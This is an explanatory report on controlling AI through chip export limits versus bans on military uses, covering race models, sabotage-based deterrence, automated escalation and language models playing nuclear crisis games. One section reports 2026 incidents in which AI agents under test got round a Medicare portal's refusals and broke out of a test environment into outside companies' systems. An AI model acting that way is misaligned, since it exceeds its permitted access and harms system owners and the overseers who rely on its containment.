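# Controlling AI through chips and frontier developers or through its military uses

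## What would be controlled under each approach?

The United States, China and other powers compete in artificial intelligence (AI) for commercial and military gain, and governments could try to make this competition less dangerous in two ways. An input control limits what a state needs to make a capability, such as enriched uranium for a bomb. For the most capable AI systems, it would cover the specialised chips, the vast computations that turn data into a model, and the few companies that carry out those computations. A use prohibition bans using a weapon or technology in a given way, whoever possesses it. For AI, it would restrict what armed forces do with the technology without limiting the technology itself.

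Both kinds of measure made news in November 2026. On 16 November the US Commerce Department filed a rule requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who had met in Shenzhen the day before, had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On 21 November a UN conference in Geneva gave itself until 2028 to work on a possible accord on autonomous weapons but did not commit to binding rules, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

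The Commerce Department's rule covers a product that companies buy, sell and rent. The Shenzhen understanding covers a decision made within a military chain of command, and the Geneva talks concern a class of weapons whose definition governments still dispute.

### From chip to model to weapon

The AI systems that draw most of the attention are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. A developer sets the weights through a training run, in which thousands of chips process an enormous body of text, images and computer code. For weeks or months, the software predicts what comes next in the data, measures its error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. Further training then shapes the model to follow instructions and carry out longer tasks.

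Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations on a chip. The largest runs take more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which few companies can pay for. Companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day are called frontier developers. Running a finished model, called inference, also needs compute, and a state that wants thousands of copies running at once needs a great deal of it.

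Very few firms work at each step of the chip supply chain. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the AI chips on the market. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the advanced ones, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their finest circuits. A newcomer would have to match decades of expertise and build factories that cost tens of billions of dollars before selling anything. A handful of states acting together can therefore decide who gets the best chips, which makes chips attractive to governments as a point of control. China is building its own supply chain, but Bessent, who has a stake in the matter, told CNBC that the Chinese are "probably many years behind".

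An armed force can get a finished model in several ways. A defence ministry can buy it as a service, as the US Defense Department did in July 2025, when it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It can also download a model whose developer has published the weights. Military programmers or contractors then have to connect the model to other tools or data, such as a store of intelligence reports, a planning tool or video from a surveillance drone. Many of the resulting systems are not used to fire weapons. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study of past attempts to restrain weapons, expect many military applications to be support tasks, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance or processing images. They add that such uses could still make a force more effective in battle by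 keeping more of it ready and shortening the time it takes to decide.

Many weapons do not depend on this chain. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes an autonomous weapon system as one that selects and engages targets "based on sensor processing rather than human input". Some old systems arguably fit that description, such as the Phalanx gun, which US Navy ships have carried since 1980. It predates modern machine learning, yet it tracks and fires on incoming missiles by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic. Newer attack drones can recognise a vehicle in the last seconds of flight, after jamming has cut the radio link, using only an image-recognition model small enough to run on a cheap onboard computer.

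Suppose an engineer trains such a model on 100,000 pictures, runs through the whole set 300 times, and uses 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP on each picture each time. The total is about 10¹⁹ FLOP, one ten-millionth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, and a single good workstation can finish the job in days. A limit on training compute low enough to cover the engineer's run would also cover a large part of the world's ordinary software research.

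### Arms control, stability and dual use

Arms control covers more than treaties. Michael Krepon's *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) traces the most commonly used definition to *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the defence analyst Morton Halperin. They described the military relation between enemies as "not one of pure conflict and opposition", because both sides gain from avoiding a war that neither wants, holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes. On this view, arms control is military restraint that rivals agree on or tacitly share for these purposes. Robert Bowie, writing in the same period, defined it more narrowly as agreements among powers to regulate some part of their military capability or potential.

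Under the wide definition, arms control covers more than disarmament. Two rivals can practise it without signing anything, and even by adding weapons. Larsen (2002) notes in *An Introduction to Arms Control* that states may agree to increase certain armaments if the increase makes a crisis safer. Arms control addresses the security dilemma, in which a government that cannot trust its rival assumes the worst about each new military programme and responds with its own. The rival does the same, and the resulting tension can itself cause a war.

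Strategic stability is the condition in which little drives that spiral. It includes crisis stability, which means that neither side has much reason to strike first when a confrontation turns dangerous, and arms-race stability, which means that neither has much reason to build more weapons. Nuclear strategists tie crisis stability to second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, because a state that is sure of this ability need not fire early for fear of losing its weapons. Henry Kissinger wrote in the same years that a control system adds to stability if it complicates the attacker's calculations and eases the defender's. One kind of stability can exist without the other. Two states that spend heavily on well-hidden missile submarines are in an arms race, but neither gains a reason to strike first. A freeze that left both with a few exposed missiles would end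 the race but make a crisis more dangerous.

The phrase also has a looser diplomatic sense. Xi speaks of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), sets it alongside trade, drug enforcement and Taiwan. In this sense it describes the whole relationship, of which nuclear forces are at most one part.

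Verification is how one party finds out whether another is keeping an agreement, and it does not always require inspectors. Scharre and Lamberth hold that states need enough transparency to see what a rival is doing, and that satellites or ordinary intelligence work sometimes provide it. They add that openness that reassures a rival may also show it where a state's own forces are weak.

AI is an extreme case of a dual-use technology, one that serves both civilian and military purposes. Scharre and Lamberth liken it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and they think a pledge of "no AI" in war would have been like a pledge of no industrialisation in the late nineteenth century. Civilian railways could carry troops and factories could make weapons, so negotiators would have struggled to say which of them such a pledge covered. But states did single out particular products of the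 industrial age, such as poison gas and exploding bullets, and Scharre and Lamberth think particular military uses of AI could perhaps be singled out in the same way.

### Where a limit can fall

A state can restrain a technology early or late in its life. The stages below follow Scharre and Lamberth's account of arms control, with possible AI measures beside the older examples.

| Stage | Earlier example | Possible AI measure |
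|---|---|---|
| Access | The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Export controls on advanced chips |
| Development | Bans on land mines and cluster munitions, which also cover production and stockpiling | A ceiling on the FLOP in a training run |
| Production | The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, with its limits on warships | A cap on the number of autonomous drones |
| Deployment | The Seabed Treaty, which keeps nuclear weapons off the ocean floor | No AI in the systems that order a nuclear launch |
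| Use | The Geneva Gas Protocol of 1925 | A human decision before any attack |

Input controls apply to the upper rows of the table and use prohibitions to the lowest. The middle rows are harder to assign. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, want a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons outright and regulates others. An outright prohibition could cover developing and producing those weapons as well as using them.

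Limits on access to chips or on AI development affect hospitals, universities and software firms as well as armies, because they all use the same chips. Limits on military use don't restrict these civilian users, but they leave the capability in place, and commanders would have to honour them during a war.

### Mutual limits, denial and rules on use

People often conflate three policies with different purposes when they talk about "controlling AI". States could accept mutual limits on compute. One state or alliance could deny compute to a rival while keeping its own. Or states could accept rules on how AI is used without limiting anyone's compute.

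The strongest advocates of mutual limits, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, fear that developers will lose control of systems more capable than humans. They argue that such a system would endanger the country that built it as much as any other, so the United States and China would both benefit from a limit that neither would dare to adopt alone.

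Denial is American policy. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said the November rule is meant to stop anyone from getting round existing restrictions through remote access, which means renting computing power in a data centre abroad instead of importing the chips (BIS, 2026). Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use in cyberspace. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026).

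Denial and mutual limits can rely on the same measures, such as counting chips and checking who rents them. But American supporters of denial see the AI gap between the two countries as protection, while advocates of mutual limits think it gives the weaker side a reason to hurry.

Rules on use have the widest support. Human Rights Watch and its partners want binding rules because they expect autonomous weapons to cause unlawful killings and make it unclear who is responsible for them. The International Committee of the Red Cross adds that such weapons, unlike bullets, can be unpredictable. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked the Geneva conference to open negotiations on a rulebook. The large military powers prefer something narrower. AP describes Russia and the United States as wanting more freedom to develop these weapons, and Bessent reported an understanding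 on "major military actions", a phrase that would seem to exclude a single drone strike.

Some sceptics think AI is too hard to control because it is a general-purpose technology that comes from the civilian world. Scharre and Lamberth, who describe this view, partly agree. They judge a ban on all military AI infeasible but see hope in controlling specific applications. Another reason for doubt is distrust between rivals, since states most need arms control when they are competing hard or fighting, which is when they trust one another least.

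### Three tests

A limit on chips and frontier developers, or on military uses of AI, must do some good, allow each side to check that the other is complying, and be one that rivals will agree to.

Controls are meant to reduce instability between major powers by giving them less reason to strike first or to race. Donald Brennan, another of the early theorists, wrote that arms control should reduce the hazards of existing armament policies by more than the risk that the controls themselves add. For AI, the added risk is mainly breakout, in which one party leaves or breaks an agreement and builds the forbidden capability before others can respond. If breakout could give one state a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on the rest, even by disabling their nuclear deterrent, then a weak agreement might be worse than none, because the honest party would have slowed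 down. A rule on use carries less of this danger because it takes no capability away from anyone, but for the same reason it may do less to calm a rival who fears the capability itself.

Verifiability is a matter of degree. A check can be reliable but too slow, or quick but so intrusive that no general staff would accept it. The two approaches also give inspectors different things to examine. A data centre that trains a frontier model is a large building that uses a lot of electricity, whereas whether a drone waits for human approval may depend on a few lines of software that its owner can change overnight.

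Negotiability is whether rivals would agree to limits and keep agreeing. Scharre and Lamberth treat a state's desire for arms control as a balance between having a weapon itself and denying it to its enemies, with the weapon's military value mattering most. Agreement is also easier when it needs only a few states. In this respect, limits on frontier compute, which few countries have, are easier to negotiate than limits on small drones, which many can build. But those few countries also have the most to give up, and agreement among a majority of other countries can't replace theirs. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom Scharre and Lamberth quote, doubts that anyone could call a ban successful if most of the world had ratified it but the states that make or use the weapon had not. In Geneva, most countries supported work towards a treaty, but any one country could block it because the conference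 required consensus.

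## How could a race between AI developers destabilise relations between states?

Limits on chips and training runs can steady relations between major powers only if the race to build better models is making those relations worse. The argument that the race has this effect starts from the belief, held by some officials and researchers, that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could soon have superintelligence and might then hold a decisive advantage over every other country. AGI would match skilled people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence would far surpass them at nearly all of it.

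Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does expert research at 100 times the human pace. If these copies sped up AI development only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year, and a small early lead could grow too large for anyone to close. The leader might gain what they call "subnuclear dominance", for example through a cyberweapon that wrecks a rival's infrastructure but leaves its nuclear forces intact. At worst, the leader might gain a "strategic monopoly" by finding the rival's submarines and mobile launchers or by building defences against the rival's missiles.

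Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, trace the idea of a race mainly to the United States. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. They judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

A government that fears a rival's lead in AI can rush its own development, which usually means testing less. It can also steal the rival's technology. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, cites a reported hack of OpenAI in 2023 and the reported theft of Google trade secrets by a Chinese national in 2024. A government can also sabotage the rival's training runs or, in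 the extreme case, attack before the rival pulls ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, though neither attack took place.

The security dilemma arises because a state's actions can look more threatening to a rival than it intends. A government may harden its data centres to protect an expensive asset, but its rival sees a project that it will soon be unable to stop. A spy inside a laboratory may only want to know how far the work has progressed, but whoever finds the intrusion has to allow for sabotage. Private ownership of the laboratories may not reassure rivals either. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers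 treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power.

These risks are harder to manage because governments cannot measure AI capability the way they can count missile silos by satellite. Rendall and colleagues describe the available assessments as imprecise and frequently wrong, so two governments could each enter a crisis expecting to win. In a crisis over Taiwan, the AI race would also make the island more valuable to both sides because of its chip factories.

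### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model in which rational AI developers accept a risk of a disaster that would ruin them along with everyone else.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so precautions make a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

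Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The teams are then alike, choose the same *s*, and each win with probability 1/*n*. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Beating a rival, instead of losing to it, is worth *s* × *e*, because the AI works with probability *s* in both cases and the difference in value is *e*. Against this gain of ε*se*/µ stands a loss of ε/*n*, the extra risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams go on trimming until the two are equal, which happens at

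*s* = µ/(*en*),

or at full safety if µ is at least *en*. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

If two teams have µ = 1 and *e* = 1, each chooses *s* = ½, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time but with no risk of disaster, so its expected payoff would double from ¼ to ½. But either team could then gain by taking fewer precautions, so the better outcome wouldn't last without some means of enforcing it.

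Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which every team knows every other team's capability. For µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The race is safer with fewer teams and less enmity between them. Surprisingly, it is more dangerous when the teams know one another's progress. The leader can then take only the precautions that its lead over the runner-up allows, and if the runner-up is close, the leader drops nearly all of them. Inspections that revealed how close two rivals were, but not how careful they were, might therefore do harm.

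Sarah Kreps, a political scientist writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. She thinks the greatest danger is a long, murky period before AGI in which governments misjudge one another, so a faster and more open race could be more stable. She is concerned with wars caused by miscalculation, whereas Armstrong and colleagues consider accidents. More openness could reduce the risk of such wars while increasing the risk of accidents.

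The model leaves out most of what worries diplomats, because teams decide only how careful to be and can't steal, sabotage, attack or sign an agreement. They also all dislike one another equally. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several of these simplifications and note that the race could unfold over time instead of reaching its equilibrium immediately. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the race as a series of moves between the United States and China. Armstrong and colleagues' model also assumes that developers know how much risk each precaution removes. In reality they disagree about it, and a team that thinks the danger is small will cut corners even without a rival.

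A later paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), compares the race with nuclear deterrence. In its model, a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, where *I* is the cost of striking, *D* the damage from retaliation and π the chance of disarming the target. With *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, the prize must be worth more than 102 if π is one half and more than 910 if π is one tenth. Fear of retaliation therefore deters the attacker. In the model's AGI race, by contrast, waiting does nothing to reduce the chance of catastrophe, because the rival may cause one anyway, so the prospect of a worse catastrophe gives a state no reason to wait. This result assumes that the loser ends up with practically nothing. If coming second were tolerable, waiting would be much more attractive.

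### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think a different kind of deterrence is already forming. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state that makes a bid for AI dominance threatens its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the AI it builds. Its rivals would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would not try.

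They describe a ladder of responses that starts with espionage and moves on to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium enrichment. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then missile strikes, then wider hostilities. They consider defence hard because data centres above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles, and burying one would take three to five times as long as an ordinary build, during which saboteurs could get at it.

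Like nuclear deterrence, the arrangement would need upkeep. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the escalation ladder clear to one another and to build large data centres far from cities. They also want an understanding that nobody will fortify these centres, modelled on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable. They would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections that distinguish an attempt to build superintelligence from a service for ordinary customers. This part of the scheme is close to a mutual limit on training, although they reject a voluntary moratorium because nobody could verify it and armed forces want the capabilities it would stop.

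Critics have doubted that a state could learn enough to act on the threat. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, objects that intelligence about a rival's AI progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war. By contrast, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), expects China to follow American work closely, because American projects probably can't keep Chinese intelligence out. But it also notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will scale up to superintelligence. Beijing might therefore detect a training run without regarding it as a bid for superintelligence.

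Red lines are a harder problem. The RAND essay finds no obvious threshold for launching an attack, and proposing one is difficult. Unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, an AI project becomes threatening gradually, through successively larger training runs. The deterrent that Hendrycks and colleagues propose depends on rivals knowing in advance what would provoke an attack, yet they themselves list defining escalation thresholds among the "wicked" problems, which have no clean solution.

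The danger of escalation grows towards the top of the ladder. According to the RAND essay, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, adds that if developers learned to resist hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Lower on the ladder, secrecy causes problems. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it useful that training runs often go wrong by themselves, since this gives a saboteur cover. But a developer who blames a software bug learns nothing about the rival's resolve, so covert sabotage may delay a project without deterring anyone.

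Spying and quiet interference are plausible because states already do both. The claim that these threats would stop a determined government is much less plausible.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI industry more resilient to attack, drawing on the Cold War measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, think data centres should stay exposed. They disagree about whether a rival fears a sudden strike on its own projects more than a project on the other side that it cannot attack.

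Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could instead show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another state's survival, for example by making public promises that would be damaging to break. But they warn that a promise binding a country today may mean little once AI has made that country far stronger, and that the people who made the promise may leave office or change their minds. They argue that reassurance would be easier if the adversary doubted that a decisive advantage was possible, because modest reassurance might then be enough to keep it from attacking.

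### Would a lead be decisive?

The fear of preventive war depends largely on whether AI could take away a rival's ability to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that it probably could not. To escape nuclear vulnerability, a state would need either a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at almost the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Even if each step were 99.9% reliable, a chain of 1,000 independent steps would succeed only about 37% of the time.

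A defender also has cheap ways to make the task harder, including decoys, random movement and systems kept off any network. Missile defence has a similar weakness, because an attacker can confuse it with decoys and manoeuvring warheads or use a weapon other than a missile. Russia's nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo appears to be partly a response to American missile defences, and Moscow began developing it before any AGI existed.

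On Fearon's account, even an AI-driven economic boom would not let one nuclear power conquer another. He gives the example of North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. Without nuclear weapons, he writes, a war between major powers resembled a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. With them, it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more nuclear risk, and a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one.

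Fearon concedes that AI could change conventional fighting over territory that neither side considers vital, and that efforts to restore a weakened deterrent could lead to a costly arms race. He also sets aside the possibility that AI could control people's minds, against which he sees no defence.

The main answer to Fearon is that countermeasures would still exist but might arrive too late. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the US Navy's Columbia class of nuclear submarines. Construction of the first boat formally began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. If AI greatly accelerated science, a rival might find weaknesses in the boats faster than the navy could rebuild them.

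Attackers face delays too. They have to manufacture new sensors and interceptors, test them and train crews, and Fearon expects this to slow any AI-designed weapon. The attacks that could come too fast for a defender to counter would therefore be mostly software attacks, above all on the computers and radio links that carry launch orders. Fearon thinks an attacker could disable these only temporarily and would still have to destroy the weapons or topple the government.

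Other writers leave the question open. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* accepts that superintelligence could produce a "wonder weapon" that overwhelms an enemy's defences. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that a decisive advantage is possible, since the winner would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear. Rendall and colleagues compare speculation about what a superintelligence could do to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. No experiment can settle the matter before such systems exist. For now, Fearon's argument is better supported, because it draws on what engineers and generals already know about complicated operations.

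Rendall and colleagues report the view that espionage would make any AI advantage short-lived. A finished model is a set of files, so a thief who copies the weights gains in an afternoon what may have cost billions of dollars to train. The thief would still need chips to run many copies, so theft would close a gap in knowledge sooner than a gap in compute. Patell and Guest point out that a rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does. But a leader that expects its advantage to leak may have a reason to use it early.

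The danger remains, because governments act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that fear of a disarming strike could prompt preventive action even if the strike were technically impossible. Published estimates of how likely such action is vary widely. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

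Disbelief in superintelligence may lower the risk of war for now. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, and that a government might then take the kind of risk Washington took in the Cuban missile crisis. A war over a data centre therefore looks unlikely in the near term. The race is more likely to lead to theft, sabotage and a more dangerous dispute over Taiwan.

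### Agents that crossed borders in 2026

The arguments so far concern what governments might do on purpose, but in 2026 AI systems caused trouble abroad while their developers were still testing them. In June, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's account that the agent found a way round after the portal refused its requests. Jose and Thomas describe the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

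The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and the portal holds no individual patients' records. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* adds that OpenAI's models reached information not meant for the public at other Australian services, including a health reporting system in Victoria. In July OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their agents got into outside systems.

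The diplomatic effect was limited. OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach in August and told Australia only on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox for reporting security flaws, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Albanese, who was in New York for the UN General Assembly, expressed Australia's "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. His government set up a task force to investigate the breach and consider whether anyone had committed a crime. The government also had to explain why its own systems had missed the intrusion.

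Australia is an American ally, and it directed its anger at OpenAI. Nobody accused Washington of an attack. The same intrusion into a Chinese ministry would have looked very much like espionage, especially to officials who already regard American AI companies as an arm of the state. If Beijing had found the intrusion before OpenAI did, it would have had to guess whether an agent had strayed during a test or an intelligence service had sent it. An incident channel between Washington and Beijing could help only if the American side knew the answer, and in the Australian case OpenAI itself did not know for two months.

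## How could military use of AI set off or worsen a war?

Armed forces already use AI to pick out targets, steer drones and sort intelligence, and these uses could start a war by accident or make an existing one harder to contain. The dangers of the race between developers, by contrast, depend largely on systems that nobody has built yet.

### Clashes at machine speed

Software can detect an incoming missile, choose a response and fire before an officer has finished reading the alert. Ships need that speed to defend themselves. But if both sides automate their defences, one side's response can trigger the other's. They may exchange fire several times before either commander knows that fighting has started, and leaders would then have to stop a battle they hadn't chosen.

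Something similar happened in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs helped to drive American share prices down by several per cent in minutes. A five-second halt on the Chicago futures exchange stopped the fall. No comparable institution could impose a pause on two rival navies.

A mistake by a single system could also set off or worsen a war. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries, which worked largely automatically, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. Britain and America were allies, so they could work out together what had gone wrong. But if an uncrewed American boat fired on a Chinese one in the South China Sea, Beijing would have to guess whether Washington had ordered it. Testing offers limited protection, because each navy can try out its software in its own drills but not against its rival's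 secret software.

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, was an early attempt to study these problems with a wargame. Players commanded forces that included autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. Wong and colleagues call the work exploratory, and one game can show how such escalation might happen but not how often.

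### Misread signals

Governments in a crisis communicate partly through military moves, such as sending bombers to a forward base or turning a ship back. These moves carry a message because the rival assumes that a leader ordered them. Once machines make some of the moves, a rival may mistake a routine software decision for a threat, or dismiss a real warning as a malfunction. Wong and colleagues think machines will probably be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis.

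To show resolve, players in the RAND game also changed how much freedom they gave their machines. In a real crisis this would be a poor signal because the rival can't see a software setting, but a government could still be tempted to use it. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study of AI models in simulated nuclear crises, cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control over them. A government could therefore strengthen its threat by giving up some control, which would also make the crisis harder to stop.

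### Commanders who trust the software too much

A decision aid combines more intelligence than any staff officer could read and returns a short recommendation. The officer is supposed to check it, but hasn't done the analysis that would have shown where its weak points were. David Leslie, an ethicist at Queen Mary University of London, calls this "cognitive off-loading" and warns that people can come to feel detached from the consequences of a strike, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*.

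Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US State and Defense Departments, says that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He told Newsweek's O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error. The error would be far more dangerous if commanders falsely assumed that a nuclear-armed rival was about to attack. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that experts convened by RAND worried about commanders launching strikes on the advice of AI assistants that had received wrong information. Such information could come from a failed sensor or be planted by an enemy.

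### Nuclear warning and hidden forces

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast takes much less. In that time, officers have to confirm the warning, and a leader has to decide whether to fire land-based missiles before they are destroyed. AI could shorten the time further by helping an attacker plan sudden strikes on radars and command posts. A government that expects such strikes has a reason to automate its response.

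On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly judged that the alarm was false. Such caution is reasonable because real attacks are rare. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million, and a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. About 99% of its alarms would be false, even though the system is right on 99.99% of days.

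Conventional fighting could also set off nuclear systems. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that attacking a rival state's algorithms and networks might blind that state and trigger a "dead hand", a fast, automated system like the one the Soviet Union developed to launch nuclear weapons.

AI may also help to find the forces that second-strike capability depends on. A mobile launcher survives by moving between sightings. If it drives at 40 kilometres an hour, then an hour after the last sighting it could be anywhere in a circle of about 5,000 square kilometres. Software that examined new satellite images within ten minutes would cut that circle to about 140 square kilometres. But if the attacker's missile then took half an hour to arrive, the circle would grow to about 2,230 square kilometres, unless the missile could change course on the way. Against submarines,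 AI could detect faint patterns in sonar recordings, but the ocean is vast and noisy. Fearon's reasons for expecting a disarming strike to fail still apply.

The mere fear that AI threatens its nuclear forces may lead a state to send its launchers out early in a crisis, keep them on higher alert or let local commanders fire without further orders. Each step protects the forces but raises the chance of an accidental or unauthorised launch. According to *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), RAND's researchers thought AI-controlled doomsday machines unlikely and were more concerned that AI would encourage humans to take apocalyptic risks.

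### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also had language models play the part of governments. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one model run all eight imaginary countries in each game. On each of 14 turns, every country chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the results. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three situations: a neutral one, one that began with an invasion and one that began with a cyberattack.

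Rivera and colleagues scored each action on a scale that included −2 for de-escalation, 28 for conventional violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. In the neutral situation, the average score of countries run by GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in roughly 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions, and a version of GPT-4 without safety training did so in about 7%. The researchers present this as a proof of concept, and all the models are now old.

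Payne's simulation used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders moved at the same time. Each publicly announced an intention and privately chose an action from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a leader's chosen action with a more violent one, and only that leader knew it was an accident.

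At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, and in the other two the accident rule raised a lesser action by GPT-5.2 to that level.

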